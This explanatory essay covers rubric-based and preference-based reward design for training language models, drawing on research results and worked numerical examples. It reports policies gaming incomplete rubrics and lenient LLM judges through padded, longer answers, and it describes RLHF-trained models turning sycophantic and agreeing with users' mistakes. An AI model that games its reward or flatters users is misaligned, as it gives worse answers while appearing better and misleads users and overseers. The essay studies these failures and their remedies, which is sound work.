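Suppose a developer has put the editor's criteria for endings and dialogue into words, but not her feeling for rhythm. If the developer trains a policy on a rubric with only those two criteria, rhythm has no effect on the score. This does no harm if good rhythm comes with good endings and dialogue. But if improving the endings and dialogue tends to spoil the rhythm, the policy will learn to write stories with worse rhythm.

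*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of trade becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several qualities, an AI system maximises a score that covers only some of them, and limited resources prevent all the qualities from rising together. One example caps the sum of the squares of the qualities, so each further point of a quality uses up more of the cap than the last. In a version for stories, with invented numbers, the cap is 200. The editor values the sum of all three qualities, but the rubric counts only the first two.

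| Stage of training | Ending | Dialogue | Rhythm | Rubric score | Value to the editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Early | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 16 | 24.5 |
| Later | 9 | 9 | 6.2 | 18 | 24.2 |
| End | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Training helps at first, because the stories gain 2 points for their endings and lose only 1.5 for rhythm. Gaining the last 2 points of rubric score lowers rhythm by 6.2 points. The stories then have the highest possible rubric score but are worse than before training.

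Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising a score that omits some qualities settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible value. They also show that the overall loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever qualities the score covers, provided that the trade-offs keep getting worse and an omitted quality can fall far enough. The proofs assume that the qualities compete and that optimisation runs to the end. In practice, a model may be able to improve on every quality at once, and developers can stop training early. The theory therefore explains how the score can rise while the overall result gets worse, but it doesn't predict how soon this will happen.

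### Where people can state the criteria

Rubrics should work best where people can say what a good answer contains, because the model then has fewer unlisted qualities to sacrifice for a higher score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, applied the method to medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. In the most successful version, an LLM judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. A summary on the company's website reports that a model trained this way scored 0.319 on a subset of HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by physicians, compared with 0.249 for one trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric.

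Viswanathan and colleagues made a similar case in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). A request for three bullet points without jargon more or less states its own criteria, so they turned each instruction into a checklist. An LLM judge scored the items, helped by small programs for those that code could check. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 and 6 points on two tests of following detailed instructions.

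Rubric scores can rise a lot. Xie and colleagues raised a policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643, using a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters. But that score measures what the policy was trained to do. HealthBench is more independent, though it also uses an LLM judge to apply written criteria. About three quarters of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, so a policy that has learned to include more will tend to do well.

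Tests with an answer key give firmer evidence. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small model on science rubrics and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. Its accuracy rose from 36.4 per cent to an average of 40.7 per cent late in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that combined rubrics for open-ended questions with checkable rewards for problems with definite answers. The combination worked better than either alone.

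### Higher scores and worse answers

A model's rubric score can rise more than its answers improve, either because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are incomplete. Researchers at Scale AI separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

To find the judge's errors, the researchers took criteria that the training judge had recently begun to mark as met and asked three stronger LLM judges to check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. The training judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied what was required, or made a related point instead of the required one. A stronger training judge made far fewer such errors, and the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

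The choice of judge affects what the policy learns, even with an identical rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with each of five judges and got HealthBench scores from 0.296 to 0.339. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about half the gain from training with the best one. Some judges' verdicts may depend too little on the text they are given. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often kept the same verdict even when the researchers reversed the answer or the criterion.

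Scale AI's researchers then tested whether a good judge was enough. They had the three reference judges compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

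The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could be bloated or subtly wrong. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, and they did not retrain the policy with more criteria against errors and padding.

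Xia and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a chat model. Its rubric score kept rising, but its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chat answers, rose from 61.8 to 70.8 per cent and then fell to an average of 67.4 late in training. Its answers grew 38 per cent longer over that last stretch. The rubrics did include criteria about conciseness, and the model's scores on them fell, but other criteria carried much more weight. The final model was still better than the untrained one, so training for too long would have lost only part of the gain.

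Neither experiment asked people which answers they preferred. The verdicts on overall quality came from language models, whose preferences can differ sharply from people's.

### Judges that prefer slop

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of published computer-science papers. A model then wrote a replacement of about the same length. LLM judges without a rubric preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time.

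Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section ought to convey. Human authors lost points on their introductions because they left out most of the results, which appear later in the paper. The models tended to write a short version of the whole paper, which met more of the criteria.

Li and colleagues corrected the rubrics by assuming that the published section was better and looking for criteria that would score it higher. A language model wrote a rubric for each missing section, and a judge used it to score both versions. Another model then read a summary of the cases in which the human version had scored worst, and rewrote the instructions for producing rubrics. It didn't see the two versions, so it had less chance to base the instructions on superficial marks of human writing. After five rounds on eight papers, human sections from five other papers scored 2.76 points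 higher than the alternatives on a ten-point scale, where they had originally scored 4.2 points lower. The new instructions gave the most weight to whether a section stuck to its purpose, and counted leaving things out as a strength.

This method depends on starting with good writing. For stories, Li and colleagues used novels by winners of the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. For papers, they used the 13 out of 400 that Meta's language model rated highest, so the standard of expert writing came partly from a model.

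They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on the new rubrics, with scores scaled so that human writing gets 10. After the first round, its score on the rubrics used in training rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but its score on a second set, written to catch the faults the trained model still had, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A further round that included the second set brought that score back to 10.4. The final model scored 9.6 on a third set, which it had not trained on.

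The story-writing model also changed in a way that its rubric score didn't reflect. The score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. An editor who cared about rhythm would probably have noticed the longer sentences.

When the Meta researcher Jason Weston announced the work in September 2026, he wrote, "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence was 38 judgements. In 18 of these, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model's version 19 times.

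Chance is very unlikely to explain such lopsided results, even with so few comparisons. They are good evidence that training improved this model's writing in the researchers' judgement. But the researchers knew which faults they had trained the model to avoid. All 38 judgements also compared the trained model only with the untrained version, so they can't show that it writes as well as a human writer or a stronger model.

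Other evidence supports the premise that LLM judges overrate AI writing. In 2026 a blogger who drafts essays with an AI model compared human-written text with a model's rewrites, without knowing which was which. The blogger preferred the human text in 90 per cent of cases, and an LLM judge preferred it in 5 per cent. This is one person's result, and the blogger admitted recognising some of the human paragraphs in a later test. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM's scores for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity tested, and tended to favour AI-written stories.

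These findings make Scale AI's medical result harder to interpret, because it relied on verdicts that LLM judges gave without a rubric. Models wrote both sets of answers, so a general preference for AI writing would not necessarily have favoured either set, but people might still have chosen differently than the LLM judges did.

### Adding a reward model

A reward model trained on the editor's choices could pick up the rhythm that the rubric misses, so adding its score to the rubric's could make rhythm count in training.

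Xia and colleagues tested such combinations on their chat model, using an existing reward model. The figures are average win rates on Arena-Hard late in training.

| Training signal | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.4% |
| Reward model alone | 77.1% |
| Sum of the two | 78.1% |
| Rubric plus the part of the reward model's score that it doesn't explain | 79.6% |

For the last of these, the researchers worked out how much of the reward model's score could be predicted from the rubric's scores for qualities such as factual reliability and communication style. They counted only the remainder as an additional quality, so the policy did not earn credit twice for the same thing. An unstated quality such as rhythm would show up in this remainder, along with the reward model's mistakes.

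The reward model contributed much more than the rubric in this test. That may be because Arena-Hard measures general preferences between chat answers, which the reward model had learned to predict. The researchers didn't try combining the two on science or medicine, where suitable reward models were not readily available. A developer would have the same difficulty with fiction, and would have to collect enough of the editor's choices to train a reward model.

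### Penalties and better-balanced rubrics

Other remedies change how the criteria count towards the score. Xia and colleagues grouped the criteria by quality, compared outputs on each quality separately and gave every quality equal weight, which raised the late win rate from 67.4 to 72.5 per cent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. Xia and colleagues tested this method too, and it reached 69.5 per cent. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

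Developers can also penalise a known form of gaming. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 43 per cent of the trained model's answers reached 4,000 characters. A penalty for length reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut off long answers, which gave shorter ones an advantage, but the penalty didn't prevent the model from learning. Li and colleagues similarly added a program that compared features of each story, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the human original. The story model's average sentence shrank from 27 words to 20, and its rubric score stayed at 8.2.

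Judges' errors need a different remedy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues had two judges score each output. When the judges disagreed strongly, the researchers replaced the score with the group's average, so that the output had no effect on training. This removed about 5 per cent of outputs and gave a HealthBench score of 0.347, compared with 0.307 from averaging the two judges' scores. This method cannot remove errors that both judges make.

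All these methods work on qualities that somebody has written down or thought to measure. Even criteria that a model adds during training cover only the differences it can find and describe. Sentence length is easy to count once somebody suspects a problem, but a developer who has never thought about rhythm won't penalize writing that spoils it.

### Asking people again

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, regularly changing which qualities are scored can avoid the loss. At each stage, the person scores the qualities where a small improvement adds the most value for the resources it uses, and replaces them before the losses in other qualities outweigh the gains. In the story example, endings and dialogue are the right qualities to score at the start, but soon after the second row of the table, rhythm becomes the better one to improve.

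The editor couldn't tell the developer to add rhythm, but she might notice that the stories were getting worse. The developer could regularly show her pairs of stories, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, in random order and without labels. If she preferred the older stories even though the rubric score had risen, the developer could go back to the earlier version and use those pairs to look for the missing criterion.

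This check needs far fewer judgements than training does. If she chose the older story in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 69 per cent, just enough to suggest a real decline. In Scale AI's medical run with the weaker judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A few rounds of comparison between those steps might have shown that training should stop.

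The same researchers found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to check. They compared the policy's usual behaviour with its behaviour when the rubric is in its prompt, and the two stopped converging at about the time the stronger judges' scores peaked. However, those judges were applying the same rubric, so this sign can reveal a judge's errors but probably not a missing criterion.

Some of the pairs should include a story by a human writer, since a policy can beat its earlier versions and still write badly. The developer should also keep some of the editor's choices out of training. If they all go into a reward model, the policy may learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and the developer will have no independent judgements left to detect this.

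## Can a reward model be more accurate than its annotators?

A reward model may be more accurate than the editor it learns from, even though it learns from all of her choices, including those she made when tired or in a hurry. Psychologists found in the 1960s that a simple equation fitted to someone's judgements can be more accurate than the person.

### Copying the clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores that best reproduced that person's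 ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to set the weights.

The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the equations' at 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons. Clinicians generally believed that telling the two groups apart depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent.

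Goldberg's explanation was that boredom, fatigue and distraction lead a psychologist to rate the same profile differently on different days. The equation keeps her usual weights and leaves out the daily variation.

### The lens model equation

To work out when a copy will beat the original, psychologists fit one weighted sum to the judge's ratings and another to the correct answers, using the same cues. The judge's accuracy, measured as a correlation, is then

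accuracy = (G × Re × Rs) + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The values below are Goldberg's, for the average psychologist and for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

| Term | Meaning | One psychologist | Average of 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the judge's weighted sum matches the one for the correct answers | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | How well a weighted sum can predict the correct answers | 0.46 | 0.46 |
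| Rs | How well a weighted sum can predict the judge's ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | How far the parts that both sums miss go together | 0.08 | 0.13 |

For one psychologist, the fitted equation has an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.31. To get her own accuracy, the formula multiplies this by 0.77 for her inconsistency, giving 0.24. Its last term adds about 0.05, because some of the apparent error in the fit was a valid pattern that the equation couldn't represent. Her accuracy is therefore about 0.29, slightly below the equation's.

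Averaging the 29 ratings largely cancels out individual lapses, so inconsistency lowers the group's accuracy by only about 0.04, while the pattern the equation misses raises it by about 0.05. The group's average rating correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, slightly better than the equation fitted to it, at 0.33. A model can therefore be more accurate than a typical annotator without being more accurate than a panel's average rating.

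A careful judge can still have a low Rs. An editor might forgive weak dialogue only when the narrator is a child, and apply that rule consistently. A weighted sum that gave dialogue a fixed weight would fit her judgements badly and miss part of her skill.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results for 259 judgement tasks from five decades of research. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of equations fitted to their judgements averaged 0.64. The equations' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. It was 0.10 when researchers gave people the values of the cues and 0.05 when people had to work them out for themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that working out the cues may be an important part of good judgement. They calculated the equations' accuracy from the lens model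 rather than testing each equation on new cases, which may somewhat overstate that accuracy.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people received feedback, because few people get it in real decisions. The equations did better on 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, though the estimate for experts was too uncertain to rule out zero. There was no difference in four weather-forecasting tasks. The two reviews share many studies, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

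These results are a poor guide to how an equation would do against the fiction editor. She is an expert and has to find the cues herself. The "correct" answer was someone's subjective opinion, as it usually is with fiction, in only four of the 52 tasks. In those four, the equations' advantage was 0.03, again too uncertain to exclude zero.

Unlike a weighted sum, a reward model takes the story itself as input and can learn that one quality matters only in combination with another, so it may preserve more of the editor's skill. But this flexibility also lets it learn her mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels, and that training a policy on their scores then amplifies the errors. How much of the editor's inconsistency a reward model removes therefore depends on how many choices it learns from.

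### The price of random error

Suppose a careful annotator would choose story A over B 55 per cent of the time. If she presses the wrong button on a random 20 per cent of pairs, the record will show A winning 53 per cent of the time. The errors have reduced A's lead over an even split from 5 points to 3, without reversing it. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, every such lead shrinks by a factor of

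1 − 2e

Detecting a lead that is k times smaller takes k² times as many labels, so at an error rate of e, each label on a close pair is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one. With 20 per cent errors, it is worth 0.36, and the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels. With 40 per cent, it is worth 0.04 and she needs 25 times as many, and with 50 per cent, no number of labels is enough.

Labelling errors remove more information when one answer in a pair is clearly better. If the careful annotator would choose A 95 per cent of the time, a 20 per cent error rate leaves each label with only about a tenth of its information about the size of A's lead. Without errors, an occasional choice of B would help show how large that lead is, but with them, a choice of B is probably a mistake.

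A common response to error is to have several people judge each pair. Three annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority that is right 89.6 per cent of the time:

0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) = 0.896

But the same money would buy single judgements of three times as many pairs. If a developer can afford 3,000 labels on close pairs, majority votes from three labels on each of 1,000 pairs are worth about 627 error-free labels, while single labels on 3,000 pairs are worth 1,080. Labelling new pairs is therefore better for training, if enough pairs are available. Repeated judgements are still useful for test items, where each answer has to be right, and for estimating how often each annotator makes mistakes.

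### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers test this reasoning by training reward models on deliberately corrupted data. Afsharrad and colleagues, whose reward model learns from degrees of preference, replaced some of the labels with random ones. About half of random labels are correct by luck, so replacing 75 per cent of the labels makes about 37.5 per cent of them wrong. The model trained on that data still picked the better answer 72.2 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. It scored 80.4 per cent when a quarter of the labels were random and 53.2 per cent, close to chance, when all of them were.

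The model was therefore right more often than its training labels, 62.5 per cent of which still matched the original choices. This isn't a strict comparison, because RewardBench contains different and possibly easier pairs. But the result is what one would expect if random errors shrink the differences between outputs and mostly preserve their order.

Label noise seems to harm policies more than reward models. A 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler found that raising the share of flipped preferences by 10 percentage points could lower a trained model's win rate by 30 points. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons after flipping some at random. The table shows how often its answers scored higher on a separate reward model than those of the same model trained by ordinary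 direct preference optimisation on the unflipped labels, so 50 per cent means no loss.

| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Correction for a known error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier pair-by-pair correction | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' pair-by-pair correction | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

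The original labels came from an AI model, so the experiment shows the effect of artificially flipping an AI's preference labels. Human mistakes may have a different effect.

Wrong labels also harm training on checkable rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, and performance was measurably worse when 20 to 30 per cent of the data was wrong. This is probably because a wrong answer key marks every correct attempt at that problem as a failure, so more attempts don't average out the error.

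### Training that expects mistakes

The second row of the table uses a correction that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, explains as subtracting the expected effect of the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the model gives the better story an 80 per cent chance of winning, and annotators are wrong 20 per cent of the time. With an error-free label, the ordinary loss would be 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.24 when the annotator chooses the better story and 2.07 when she chooses the worse one. The average of these, weighted by how often each happens, is also 0.22, so over many labels the errors no longer bias the training. However, the correction can't restore the information lost to annotator errors, and it makes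 individual losses vary more.

It also requires the developer to know the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that most real annotation has an error rate of 5 to 20 per cent, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39 per cent for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. If those errors were random, a developer would need about 20 times as many labels as with error-free data. Some of the labels counted as errors may instead reflect reasonable disagreement. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates the rate from a small set of clean labels, and a developer could use gold items in much the same way.

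The last two methods in the table instead adjust each pair separately. Luo and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 if the model agrees with the label or only mildly disagrees. It falls as the disagreement grows, and when it is below one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite choice.

Wrong labels are hard to identify this way. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true scores, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a given label was flipped as often as the lower-scoring output wins under Bradley and Terry's formula. When the scores differ by 1, that is 27 per cent of the time. If an annotator makes a surprising choice between two similar stories, nobody can tell from that choice alone whether she made a mistake.

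In the language-model experiment, the new method flagged only about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat ordinary training when the researchers flipped no labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the model's confidence in general.

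Such caution can make results worse when labels are good. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), robust versions of the training did slightly worse than the standard methods at low error rates and better at high ones. This is a particular risk with a skilled editor, whose most valuable choices may be the ones the model predicts poorly.

### Trusting some annotators more

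When a developer weights annotators' votes by accuracy, and their errors are independent and each answer is equally likely to be right, the best weight is

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

This gives a weight of 2.2 to an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.4 to one who is right 60 per cent of the time. The better annotator should outweigh five of the less accurate ones who all disagree with her.

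Bradley and Terry's formula can also account for each annotator's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several studies that do this by giving each annotator a parameter, which typically multiplies the difference between two outputs' scores. When the difference is 1, an annotator with a parameter of 2 chooses the better output 88 per cent of the time, and one with a parameter of 0.5 chooses it 62 per cent of the time.

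*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' error rates with Dawid and Skene's method, then gives pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two on a pair, its agreement score is 0.03, compared with 1 if they are unanimous. A further step keeps every pair's weight at one half or more. Huang and colleagues report better results than with ordinary training. However, a split vote can also mean that two experts noticed something the other three missed, and the model would learn less from that pair under this method.

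Estimating error rates from votes requires several people to judge the same items. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by learning each annotator's skill while training the model:

chance of a label = skill × model's probability for that label + (1 − skill) / number of possible labels

The method rates an annotator as more skilled, and gives them more influence, when their labels fit what the model has learned from everyone else. On three sets of real crowdworkers' labels, such as whether a comment was a personal attack, it beat the best of several alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

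That test favoured the method, because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the established answers. The task was also to sort texts into categories rather than compare them. With two possible labels, the lowest skill the formula allows for is random guessing. One crowdworker matched the established answers only 9 per cent of the time. Reversing that person's labels would have made them very useful, but the formula can only give them zero weight.

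### Sending work to the right person

Giving each annotator a single skill score is too simple if people are good at different things. How far to trust a judgement then depends on both who made it and what it was about, which Oliver Daniels-Koch and Rachel Freedman called the expertise problem in 2022.

Suppose one editor is right about 90 per cent of crime stories and 60 per cent of romances, and another is the reverse. On close pairs, the rule for random error gives these values per label:

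- If the developer assigns stories at random and ignores who judged them, the labels are 75 per cent accurate and worth 0.25 each.
- If she still assigns them at random but weights each label by the editor's skill in that genre, they are worth 0.34 on average.
- If she sends each story to the editor who knows the genre, they are worth 0.64.

Weighting can only discount a poor judgement that the developer has already paid for, whereas routing avoids buying it.

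It is hard to find out which annotators are good at which tasks. Ghiasvand and colleagues extend their method to learn each annotator's skill on each task separately. A developer could also use gold items, but would need a large set of them for every genre. Goldberg found that the most accurate psychologist differed from one group of patients to another. Neither a judge's predictability nor their agreement with the group reliably identified whose equation would do best. Routing may also leave only one person judging the crime stories, so others need to judge some of the same stories to reveal her peculiarities.

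### When the errors have a direction

Averaging reduces only the errors that don't favour any particular kind of output. Suppose the editor chooses the longer story whenever she is tired. Her choices then contain a consistent preference for length, and a reward model trained on more of them learns that preference more reliably. In the lens model, such a preference lowers G, the match between her weights and the right ones. A model fitted to her choices copies those weights, so removing her inconsistency doesn't correct them. Adding annotators who share the preference doesn't correct them either.

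Luo and colleagues simulated this by making label flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured error as the angle between the learned and true preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Ordinary training had an error of 0.59, the best correction reduced it only to 0.57, and training on the correct labels gave 0.15.

A method can do much better if it has the right feature. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a program to flip up to 40 per cent of preferences according to properties of the answers, such as their length. At 40 per cent, ordinary direct preference optimisation predicted the correct choice 51.9 per cent of the time, and the correction for a fixed error rate did so 47.7 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues reached 70.8 per cent by training a second model to predict from the answers' lengths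 which labels were wrong. But they knew to include length because they had written the program that made the errors, and a developer who doesn't suspect length has no reason to include it.

People can also be wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports on datasets in which people chose between clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. Their choices contradicted the task's programmed score 60 per cent of the time in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. The people may have been judging something other than what the program measured. But if the score was right, a reward model trained on more of these choices would become more reliably wrong. The developer could do better by reversing every label, but would need some correct answers from another source to know that.

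## What happens when annotators make the same mistakes?

When annotators share a mistake, the reward model learns it as part of what makes an output good, and more labels only reinforce it. The reward model can then score a bad output above a good one, and training pushes the policy towards the bad one.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose annotators compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and choose the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer should score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, more than the right one. After 100 comparisons, the developer might still hope that the two answers score equally. After 10,000, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annotators' rate runs from 59 to 61 per cent, so the wrong answer clearly scores higher. Majority voting increases the error rate. If five annotators each have this preference and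 vote independently, the majority picks the wrong answer 68 per cent of the time.

Suppose also that when both answers have the same tone, these annotators choose the right one 80 per cent of the time. Being right is then worth ln 4, or 1.39 points. A confident tone must be worth about 1.79, since it outweighs being right and still leaves a lead of 0.41. If the two effects simply add up, the fitted scores are:

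| | Hesitant | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 1.79 |
| Right | 1.39 | 3.18 |

A confident right answer scores highest, so training does little harm on questions the policy can answer. It does harm mainly when the policy is uncertain, because leaving out that uncertainty adds 1.79 points to the score, whether or not the answer is right.

Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. For example, annotators might choose the confident wrong answer over the hesitant right one 60 per cent of the time, when the policy at first gives the two equally often. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 1, the best policy also gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, it does so 98 per cent of the time.

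### Length and confidence

Annotators often favour long answers, and some reward models learn to do the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is right. Each model compared a wrong answer with a right one of similar length, then with a right one padded to about 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance on the first comparison but usually picked the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were instead more likely to reject a right answer when it was padded.

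Annotators seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) searched preference datasets for expressions of both and found that annotators tended to reject hedged answers. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A reward model showed the same pattern, scoring plain statements 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones lowest. Tone may also affect whether annotators notice errors, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that assertive writing skews their judgements of factual accuracy.

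Current reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the accuracy of the five models they tested fell by 22.6 per cent on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. These tests don't show how much of this preference the models learned from people.

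### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Researchers have traced the shared error behind it from annotators' choices to the behaviour of finished models in more detail than any other.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, then fitted weights to these features to predict the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage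 points, but together the features predicted 71.3 per cent of unseen choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Their other experiment used 266 popular misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that persuasively agreed with a mistaken user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers had not written the questions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Across the whole set, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95 per cent of the time when the correction came without an explanation. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring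 of 4,096 attempts.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to what users wanted to hear and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same kind of training can make a model more or less sycophantic. They prove that light training makes a policy more sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answers it would already write earn higher rewards, on average, than the correcting ones. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can have the same effect. Annotators can favour agreement in most pairs without light training increasing sycophancy.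 If agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average reward is slightly higher for correction, because the large reward gap in the tenth pair outweighs the small gaps in the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

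The newest evidence suggests that annotators have no strong general taste for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets validated the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

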